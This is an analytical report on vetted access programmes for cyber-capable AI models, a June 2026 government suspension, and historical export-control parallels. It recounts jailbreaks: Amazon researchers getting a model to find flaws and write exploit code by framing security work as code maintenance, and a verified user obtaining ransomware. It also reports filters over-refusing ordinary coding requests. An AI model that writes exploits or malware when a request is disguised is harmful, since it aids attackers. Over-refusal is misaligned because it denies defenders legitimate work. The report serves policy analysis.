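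| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, checking patches | None stated | None stated |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | None stated | None stated |

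Anthropic offers the same models, including Mythos 5.2, in every tier and varies the tasks they will do. OpenAI varies both the tasks and the models. Daybreak Blue loosens the filters on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, but Astra and the newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models keep their ordinary filters unless the customer has Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval on top of Red. An individual can therefore use Anthropic's strongest model for defensive work, while OpenAI loosens the filters for individuals only on models below the top of its range. OpenAI says it is working on loosening Astra's filters for Blue customers.

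Both companies demand more secure accounts from customers with more dangerous access. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and log in with a physical security key. Organisations in Anthropic's Defense tier must use multi-factor authentication and replace their programs' login keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, they also need a phishing-resistant login method. The Red Team tier adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. These rules make it harder to steal an approved user's login, but Anthropic only asks organisations to attest that they follow them.

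Anthropic stores data from everyone in the programme to look for misuse, except organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos, as long as they use the models for internal work. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, so customers who want it have to arrange it separately.

Some activities are prohibited in every tier. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. OpenAI permits work only on systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. Both companies warn that approved users may still be blocked from doing legitimate work. This happened to the researchers who used verified access to attack Android applications.

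Approval for security work doesn't change the biology filters. A hospital that wanted Mythos for both its security team and its virologists would also have to apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program.

### A bug bounty hunter, a testing firm and a bank

An independent bug bounty hunter who applies to Anthropic needs a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, and she may have to take a live selfie. She describes her work and accepts the terms, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Independent bounty research counts as internal use, so she needs no further permission to report what she finds. On Pro, the cheapest plan in the programme, she has to buy usage credits to use Mythos.

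Her access covers checking whether a suspected flaw is real, but not developing exploits. Exploit development belongs to the Red Team tier, which is closed to individuals. This could be a problem because companies often want a working demonstration before they pay a bounty, and the rules don't make clear where "validation" ends and an exploit begins.

It is also unclear how much experience she needs. Claims Journal describes eligible researchers as those with a record of reported vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's help page doesn't list one among the things an individual has to prepare. If Anthropic turns her down, she can reapply after seven days with better evidence. An attacker can reapply too, although the identity check should make the attempts easier to connect.

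Now take a testing firm with five employees. It needs the Red Team tier, and the simplest proof is one of several credentials in the firm's own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for a CVE, a publicly catalogued flaw. A firm without any of these has to meet all of the following conditions:

- its business registration is at least a year old
- it has public information about its testing services
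- at least two of its testers hold certifications in offensive security
- it can supply a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the last 12 months

An established firm could probably gather this in a day. A firm that two experienced testers founded six months ago would be too newly registered to qualify, unless it had one of the other credentials. The bug bounty hunter would have a similar problem if she registered a company to get into the Red Team tier, because she is only one tester. A recent CVE credit in the company's name would solve this, though Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval even to applicants who meet the listed conditions.

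While the firm waits for a decision, Anthropic gives it Defense access if it qualifies. Red Team approval covers only work on the firm's own systems, so the firm has to apply again to test clients' systems, which is how it makes its money. The second application takes about another week. At the target speeds, the firm waits three weeks before it can use the model on a paid job, but Red Team reviews currently take longer than their target.

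A large bank has more staff for the paperwork and probably has most of the evidence already. Its whole security department can use the Defense tier. For its in-house red team, the employees who test the bank's own systems by attacking them, it can submit the cybersecurity section of its annual report or a security certificate such as ISO/IEC 27001. It also has to name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show the team's competence with certifications, published work or a redacted test report.

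If the bank also wants the Specialized tier, it has to show that it is authorised to test something like an interbank transfer system and explain which tasks the Red Team tier doesn't allow. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. If the bank is admitted, its access covers only 25 people, including every administrator on its Anthropic account. If it exceeds that limit, Anthropic cuts off access for all of them until the number comes down.

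JPMorganChase, one of Glasswing's original partners, is among the members Anthropic moves into this tier. A competing bank has to apply.

Some defenders don't have time to apply or to use a model themselves. Anthropic (2026) launched two more services for them on 8 October. OSS Scanner gives open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program sends engineers as well as models to the people who protect systems such as power grids and water supplies. A volunteer maintainer can therefore get a restricted model's findings without going through the tiers, although someone still has to fix the flaws.

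### Who can build a business on access

Anthropic's rules for client work depend on what the customer can do with the model. In August, Anthropic argued that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to the model, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards an attack. A customer who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do that.

Anthropic therefore distinguishes three kinds of business:

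| Business | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The testing firm's staff use the model and send the client a report | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Customers click "scan" and receive a list of suggested patches | Open for defensive work only |
| Unconstrained product | Customers type their own instructions to the model | Not yet available |

These rules favour companies that sell labour over those that sell software. The testing firm can sell penetration tests if its employees run the model and review the results. A start-up whose product automates penetration tests can't get approval, even if its customers never write a prompt, because constrained products are limited to the Defense tier. The start-up could still sell to customers who have their own approval, since Anthropic lets users of some outside platforms apply for the Defense and Red Team tiers.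 Its market would be much smaller than that of a competitor whose product needs no restricted model.

OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak customers to resell access or build it into products. The exception is a partner programme that lets approved security companies use its models in their products and services without giving customers access to the models themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names sixteen participants, including consultancies such as Accenture, KPMG and PwC, and security vendors such as CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks. Most are large, but the list also includes more specialised firms such as SpecterOps.

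A company that builds a business on access also risks losing that access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation of its policies, and it can remove a company for serving customers without approval. OpenAI states that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee admission to Daybreak.

### How many people want access

In June, before Anthropic opened applications for Mythos, Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for Mythos Preview, and that security vendors, researchers and infrastructure operators were scrambling for access. On its October help page, Anthropic attributes delays in Red Team reviews to high demand. A shortage of reviewers could equally explain the delays, and the number of applications would be needed to tell which is the cause.

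In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Its Glasswing programme included roughly 200 organisations, which is at most about one in a thousand of those if "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000.

OpenAI's target of thousands of individuals was closer to that scale, but it may not match the number admitted. The number of people each company rejects would be more informative. In the theoretical example of vetting, 91% of rejected applicants were legitimate, and only the developers have the data to calculate the real percentage.

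### Complaints about filters and about vetting

The day after Anthropic released Fable 5, *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quoted Valentina Palmiotti, a well-known security researcher at IBM. She complained that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even one to read a blog post. IBM had joined Project Glasswing the month before, so it had access to the restricted model, though Palmiotti herself may not have.

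Matt Suiche, another security researcher, also criticised the filters but defended starting with strict ones, according to AIChief's *Security Researchers Raise Alarms Over Anthropic Fable's Guardrails*. There is a good case for this, because a developer can loosen a filter within weeks but can't take back an exploit that its model has already written. Anthropic then loosened the filters, though not for exploit development.

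Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes both a wrongly blocked request and a wrongly allowed one. In April, Helton asked Claude for help with new configuration options in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and Anthropic's filter blocked the request as a cybersecurity violation. Helton applied to the Cyber Verification Program and was approved a few days later. Although the approval came with a warning that some work, such as writing ransomware, was still forbidden, Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware for Helton.

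Helton concluded that the checks weren't very robust and that the ban on ransomware was weakly enforced. This was one person's test of an older model under the earlier programme, and Helton doesn't report whether the ransomware would have worked in a real attack. Anthropic has since made its checks for offensive work much more demanding, but the checks for an individual in the Defense tier are still mainly an identity check and the applicant's own description of the work.

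Helton compares the programme to the "know your customer" rules for banks, which must identify their customers, learn what normal activity looks like and examine risky customers more closely. US law can hold a bank liable for what criminals do with its services, and deliberately ignoring the signs is no defence. Helton suspects that Anthropic may want similar evidence of diligence in case a victim sues it over an attack that used its model. If so, the company would benefit from vetting that looks careful even if it stops few attackers. The much longer list of requirements in October could reflect that motive, a real concern for safety, or both.

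We can't estimate how common these problems are from public complaints, because people who had no trouble with the filters had little reason to write about them. A useful survey would also have to include security professionals who never complained or applied. It would need separate questions about routine defence and exploit work, since a block is usually a mistake for routine defence but not for exploit work.

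### Picking winners in the security industry

Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as a new centre of power in cybersecurity. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. A vendor with access to a restricted model might find flaws and build products that vendors without access can't.

Both developers' choices initially favoured large companies. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which all sell security products and are also in OpenAI's partner programme. IBM and Cloudflare, which had Mythos Preview by May, are in OpenAI's programme too. An early lead could last, because a vendor that finds more flaws attracts more customers and learns more from their systems. There is no direct evidence yet that these companies have gained market share from early access.

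Smaller vendors have begun to advertise their admission. Cycode and Cymulate both announced that they had joined the Cyber Verification Program, and Cymulate told customers that the access would strengthen its research. In August, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* that the security company ArmorCode had gained verified access to Anthropic's "most advanced Claude models". At the time, the programme covered Opus and Sonnet but not Mythos, so customers could easily have overestimated ArmorCode's access. Anthropic vets the company and its purpose, but doesn't certify the quality of its product.

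These announcements are evidence that access isn't limited to the largest companies. They also suggest that vendors expect customers to care about access, which puts pressure on competitors to apply.

Anthropic competes with some of the companies it vets. On 21 August, it put Mythos 5 into its own product, Claude Security, and announced that Mythos was "coming soon" to its partners' tools. It charged Enterprise customers only for the tokens. A vendor that buys the same tokens at list price has to charge more to cover its other costs. This resembles Besanson's model of a provider that competes with its own customers. However, Anthropic had a safety reason to start with its own product, since it controls what users of Claude Security can ask the model to do. It opened applications for other companies' products in the autumn.

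OpenAI responded to this criticism in April, when it was expanding its programme and Anthropic's was still very small. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But OpenAI still has to choose among applicants, and its criteria for Daybreak include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a company with thousands of customers can demonstrate more easily than a new one.

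Anthropic has presented its limits as temporary, and at Glasswing's launch it suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be the best place for large security projects like this. Under the October rules, Anthropic still decides who gets access. If such a body also made that decision, vendors wouldn't have to ask a potential competitor for permission.

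It isn't clear whether any competition authority is examining selective access, but antitrust officials have commented on possible safety agreements between AI developers. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The issue would become relevant to selective access if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on whom to admit, instead of each deciding alone.

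### Governments whose firms were left out

European officials objected within weeks of Glasswing's launch. On 21 April, Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, called for all relevant institutions to have access to Mythos "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misuse, so he was asking for a longer list of approved institutions, not a public release.

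StartMag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic* describes large American banks hurrying to fix thousands of vulnerabilities while European banks had no access to Mythos. Japan had obtained access by then. The exclusion probably did the least damage in commercial software that American and European banks both use, because a flaw that an American bank finds leads to a patch for everyone. European banks were worse off with software they had written themselves, which no Glasswing partner was going to check.

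The European Commission negotiated with Anthropic for access to the model. According to Banking Exchange, Anthropic briefed the Commission's representatives on the model's abilities, and the Commission sought a way for European banks and companies to test their defences with it. By May, the two sides had met four or five times, but the Commission still didn't have access, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The EU can classify certain models as systemic risks under its AI Act, but it hadn't used that power. That classification is a way to regulate a model, and it isn't clear that it could force a company to supply one.

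Payment Expert (2026) reports that George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission and the member states to offer the company's support. A Commission spokesman welcomed the offer. Excluded customers may therefore turn to a rival, as blocked ones may. OpenAI, the rival in this case, was also vetting its customers.

NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access when Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). British banks were still waiting for access in mid-July. Seers' *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* reported that a government adviser saw the banks' lack of access as a reason for Britain to build its own AI capabilities.

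These banks can apply to the October programme because its published requirements don't include being American. A British or German bank applies for the Defense and Red Team tiers on the same terms as an American one. But the US government takes part in reviewing applications to test interbank transfer systems in the Specialized tier, and Anthropic sets no deadline for those decisions.

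## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released public and restricted versions of its new model, the US government ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to both. Anthropic took both offline that evening. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter filter.

### From a jailbreak report to an export order

The order followed a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a partner in Project Glasswing. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5 soon after the launch. They got the model to identify several software flaws by presenting security work as ordinary code maintenance. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

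*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about an unrelated matter, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's rivals. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

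Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and cited a national security threat without explaining it. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and customers lost access by about 10 p.m.

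Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. US export rules treat supplying controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

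Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

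### The government's reasons

The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Most of the public explanation comes from officials and advisers who spoke to reporters or posted online.

Their main complaint was about Anthropic's response to the jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that it would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Another official said the government hadn't acted against rival models because they didn't surpass the bar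 set by Mythos.

Officials were also concerned about who was using the restricted version. Albergotti's source said the government suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

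According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. If so, the jailbreak may have triggered an order that some officials already wanted.

Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon after refusing to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. CyberScoop quoted Senator Mark Warner asking whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. It isn't clear from the public record how much each reason mattered.

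Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He said it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially those that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic argued from the start that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and its later tests on weaker models supported this. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they described Anthropic's Mythos-class models as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

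Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request and also signed the letter. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work. A model that repairs code has to recognise its flaws, and defenders need tests to confirm that a patch works. She concludes that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence, and that attackers would still have foreign and open-weight models.

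These arguments show that the reported results gave attackers little they didn't already have, but they are weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak could have unlocked. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws themselves. If those flaws were easy to find, weaker models would find them too, and their success wouldn't rule out that the jailbreak also worked on harder flaws that only Fable could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to check how thoroughly it looked for them.

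Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic published its summary of their view on the day the department lifted the controls.

### Why the restricted version closed too

A jailbreak of Fable 5 gave Mythos 5 customers no new capabilities, because Anthropic had already lifted the cybersecurity filters for them, so the jailbreak alone is a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders. But the two products are the same model, and Amazon described its finding to officials as access to parts of Mythos. An official who thinks the public version's filter has failed may conclude that the whole model is unsafe to export. The suspicions about Glasswing's membership gave officials a separate reason to include Mythos 5.

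Selling one model as two products therefore has a risk that the theory of versioning leaves out. Anthropic's vetted customers lost access partly because of a weakness in a product they didn't need. Training a separate model for them, as OpenAI does, might not have helped, because one government order can cover both models.

Vetting made it easier to restore access. The government could approve a list of named organisations for Mythos 5, and some of them got it back five days before Fable 5 returned. It couldn't have reviewed Fable 5's users this way, because Anthropic had released that model to hundreds of millions of people. However, vetted access remained subject to negotiation. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access to other Glasswing partners, American and foreign.

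### What customers lost

Fable 5's ordinary customers could still use Opus 4.8, the model that already answered their blocked requests, so for almost three weeks they lost the difference between the two models. Subscribers also lost some of the two weeks for which Anthropic had intended to include Fable 5 in their plans. They got about four days in June and another seven in July, when they could use at most half of their weekly allowance on it.

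Security teams with Mythos 5 lost more, because no public model offered the same abilities with so few restrictions. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences before attackers caught up (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). The suspension left them less time to do so.

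Even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, companies would have had trouble using the model, because many security teams include foreign nationals. A bank might have had to let some engineers use it while keeping it from colleagues working on the same system. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality.

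There appear to be no published figures on how many customers moved to rivals. Some work would have been easy to move, since GPT-5.5 was on sale and many of the open letter's signatories worked in a field that already used several developers' models. But Fable 5 had been available for less than four days, so few companies could have come to depend on it. Even good figures would therefore be weak evidence of how customers react to losing a model they have used for months.

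The suspension may reduce trust in the longer term. A company that builds a product on one model now knows that a government can force the model's withdrawal within hours, which is a reason to keep a second supplier. Anthropic had a lot to lose from a longer suspension, because it had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### A stricter filter

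To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report. It does so in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company didn't publish the size of the increase.

Moussouris had correctly predicted that blocking the technique would hinder defenders, though she was wrong that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully block it. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations affected by the filter will never qualify for Mythos. If weaker models can do the same work, the new classifier's main benefit was letting Anthropic sell the model again.

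The filter model can illustrate how the threat of a suspension changes a developer's choice. Take the developer that loses 80% of its blocked customers and bears 2% of the harm from attacks, which chose the loose filter. Now suppose that each harmful request its filter misses has some chance of leading to a suspension, and that a suspension would cost it $100 million. The monthly costs, again with invented figures, are:

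| Chance of suspension per missed request | Loose | Medium | Strict | Very strict | Developer picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $14,000 | $19,000 | $41,000 | $120,900 | Loose |
| 0.1% | $1,014,000 | $319,000 | $141,000 | $210,900 | Strict |
| 1% | $10,014,000 | $3,019,000 | $1,041,000 | $1,020,900 | Very strict |

A small threat corrects the developer's carelessness by leading it to choose the strict filter, which is best for society. If the threat is larger, the developer chooses the very strict filter, which costs society $195,000 a month instead of $100,000 because it blocks 100,000 more harmless requests and stops hardly any more attacks.

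The threat may be less predictable than this, because the report that led to the order described work that Anthropic considers harmless. A developer that can't tell which failures will provoke the government has a reason to block anything that might look bad in a report. Moussouris believes every American developer is now under this pressure. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration, and another person described the result as "a de-facto licensing regime". Customers still pressed for less blocking, and Anthropic loosened the filter in September.

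The order could also have discouraged developers from cooperating with the government. A legal expert quoted by Bloomberg Government asked why developers would volunteer for testing that might lead to such drastic action. Anthropic instead promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify it of significant jailbreaks, and supply computing power for its research. But Anthropic's main product had just been suspended, so its promises aren't a good guide to what other developers would volunteer.

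### A scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. When Fable returned, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate software flaws.

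An assessor scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools or models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The jailbreak works for one flaw only | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | The jailbreak works on the first or second try |
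| Discoverability | Finding the jailbreak takes months of specialist work | It is already public, or almost anyone could find it |

The sum of the scores determines the level. Assessors may not lower it, but they may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix will be available soon. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

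Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Amazon's jailbreak would also rate CJS-0 if one accepts Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same work. An official who believed the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's special abilities would score the capability gain much higher, and might add a high score for discoverability because the technique was so simple. The scale would have narrowed the dispute in June, though not settled it, to a question both sides could test by giving the same tasks to other models.

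If a jailbreak's severity is measured by the capability it adds beyond existing tools, then when one developer releases a powerful model with weak filters, jailbreaks of everyone else's models become less severe by definition. This measure makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it could hide a rise in total risk, as could safety frameworks that measure a model's risk relative to its competitors.

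Who scores a jailbreak's severity also matters. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes developers who listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide alone when to fix them. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 and promises to start work immediately on the most severe ones, but the proposal doesn't give an independent assessor the final say. In late November, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft.

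## Earlier products sold in restricted and unrestricted versions

The US Commerce Department took over most controls on encryption exports in 1996, thirty years before it ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but only a weakened version to most foreign buyers. The US military also gave civilians a less accurate GPS signal than its own. A software company sold a hacking tool only to customers it had vetted, and OpenAI held back the largest version of an early language model.

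| Restricted product | Who was excluded | Period | What weakened or ended the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | Most foreign buyers | Cold War to 2000, with weak versions freely exportable from 1992 | Foreign competitors, the internet and open-source software |
| Accurate GPS signal | Civilians and unauthorised militaries | 1990 to 2000, with one break | Services that corrected the error |
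| Cobalt Strike | Anyone the seller hadn't approved | 2012 to the present | Pirated copies |
| Largest GPT-2 model | The general public | February to November 2019 | An outside replica, then OpenAI's own release |

### Weaker encryption for foreign buyers

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each additional bit in the key doubles the work. US law treated encryption products as munitions, so a company needed a licence for each export and had to name the final customer. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes a 1992 deal that simplified approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer at the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month, but would have needed over 5,000 years to break a 56-bit key, the length used in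 the US government's own standard.

U.S. export rules on encryption also weakened the encryption that Americans could buy. A typical American computer company made more than half of its sales abroad. To sell strong encryption at home, it had to build two versions that could still communicate with each other, and foreign customers would know they were getting the weaker one. Most American customers didn't care enough about security to make this worthwhile. Splitting an AI model costs much less, because a developer can put different filters on the same parameters.

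Foreign companies filled part of the gap. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit standard. The study also quotes an official advisory committee on Brokat, a German company that had barely existed four years earlier. Brokat offered stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and by 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market. Encryption accounted for at most 10% of its revenue, so its American competitors had lost much more than encryption sales. A rival that wins customers from an AI developer by blocking fewer security requests might likewise take the rest of their business.

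Hoffman and colleagues received some of their funding from Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned for looser export rules. Their count of products also doesn't measure lost sales. They summarise a 1996 government study which found that American software still dominated world markets. Its sponsors, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), had an interest in finding that the export rules did little harm. Yet the study also found that some customers chose foreign products over American ones that looked weaker, because they couldn't check how strong the encryption was.

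The law on munitions made the problem worse. Diffie and Landau explain that officials had to block an export they considered dangerous even if the buyer could easily get an equivalent product elsewhere. The rules for ordinary dual-use goods, such as vehicles and aircraft, did take foreign availability into account. In the filter model, foreign availability corresponds to the share of blocked attackers who succeed with a substitute. A rule that ignores this share will keep restrictions in place after they have stopped working.

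### How the encryption rules changed

The U.S. government gradually shifted its encryption export controls from restricting which products could be sold to restricting who could buy them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, it first eased the rules for sales to financial institutions. In 1998 it did the same for insurance companies and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms. It also relaxed controls on 56-bit products generally, though by then users around the world wanted 128-bit keys.

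Under new export rules issued on 14 January 2000, encryption key length hardly mattered. Companies could export widely sold "retail" products after a single review, which the government was supposed to finish within 30 days. For other products, the rules depended mainly on the buyer, and foreign companies could often buy products that foreign governments couldn't. The rules therefore vetted customers, but more by type than by intended use.

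Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the change. The internet created demand for encryption and made software harder to keep inside a country. Foreign programmers could add strong encryption to open-source programs themselves. European governments stopped following American policy after reports that the United States was intercepting their companies' communications. The US military also wanted to buy cheaper commercial software, but manufacturers wouldn't make it secure enough as long as they couldn't export it.

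PGP, an email encryption program, got around the export controls in printed form. Its keys were much longer than the controls allowed, and a grand jury investigated its author, Philip Zimmermann, for over a year. MIT Press then published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government never challenged the book, and the grand jury dropped the case.

Diffie and Landau judge that export controls limited the spread of encryption for forty of the fifty years they were in force. The controls worked while few people outside governments needed encryption and few companies abroad could supply it. AI developers can't expect those conditions, because many customers already want the restricted capability and several competitors are close behind.

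### Weak encryption that outlasted the rules

Companies had built the weak export mode into the software that secures web connections, and many websites still accepted it 15 years after the rules changed. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that 8.4% of 539,000 popular websites scanned in March 2015, or about 45,000, supported an export-grade version of Diffie-Hellman, a method for agreeing on a secret key.

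Modern browsers never asked for this version, but an attacker who controlled the connection could ask for it on a browser's behalf. The attack, called Logjam, works as follows:

1. The browser asks the website for an ordinary secure connection.
2. The attacker intercepts the request and changes it to ask for the export version.
3. The website replies with a 512-bit prime number, which is short enough to attack, and signs the reply. The signature doesn't cover which version the website has chosen.
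4. The attacker relabels the reply as an ordinary one, and the browser accepts it.
5. The attacker works out the secret key and can then read or alter the traffic.

The last step would normally take too long, but most websites used the same few primes. Adrian and colleagues spent a week of computation on each of the two most popular primes, which 92% of the vulnerable sites used, and could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes. Threatpost describes two more attacks from the same period, FREAK and DROWN, that also exploited leftover export-grade encryption.

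A hosted AI model is much easier to fix than exported encryption. If Anthropic finds that an old filter is unsafe, it can replace the filter for every customer at once, whereas nobody could update 45,000 websites. Open-weight models are more like exported encryption because old copies stay in use. But when Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi's training, it made the model less skilled without creating a hidden weakness in users' own security.

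### A less accurate GPS signal for civilians

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive from several satellites. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the US military varied the satellites' clocks so that civilian receivers miscalculated their distance from the satellites. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) gives the resulting accuracy as 100 metres, 95% of the time. Military receivers had encryption keys that removed the error, which made them accurate to about 21 metres. The signal was free for civilians, so access to the more accurate version depended entirely on having a key.

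Too few U.S. troops had the restricted version of GPS during the Gulf War. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, many soldiers used commercial receivers that they had brought or their families had sent, and the Pentagon stopped degrading the public signal so that these would work properly. Spirent, which makes GPS test equipment, says the degradation was off from August 1990 to July 1991. AI developers could have a similar problem if slow vetting leaves defenders relying on the public version.

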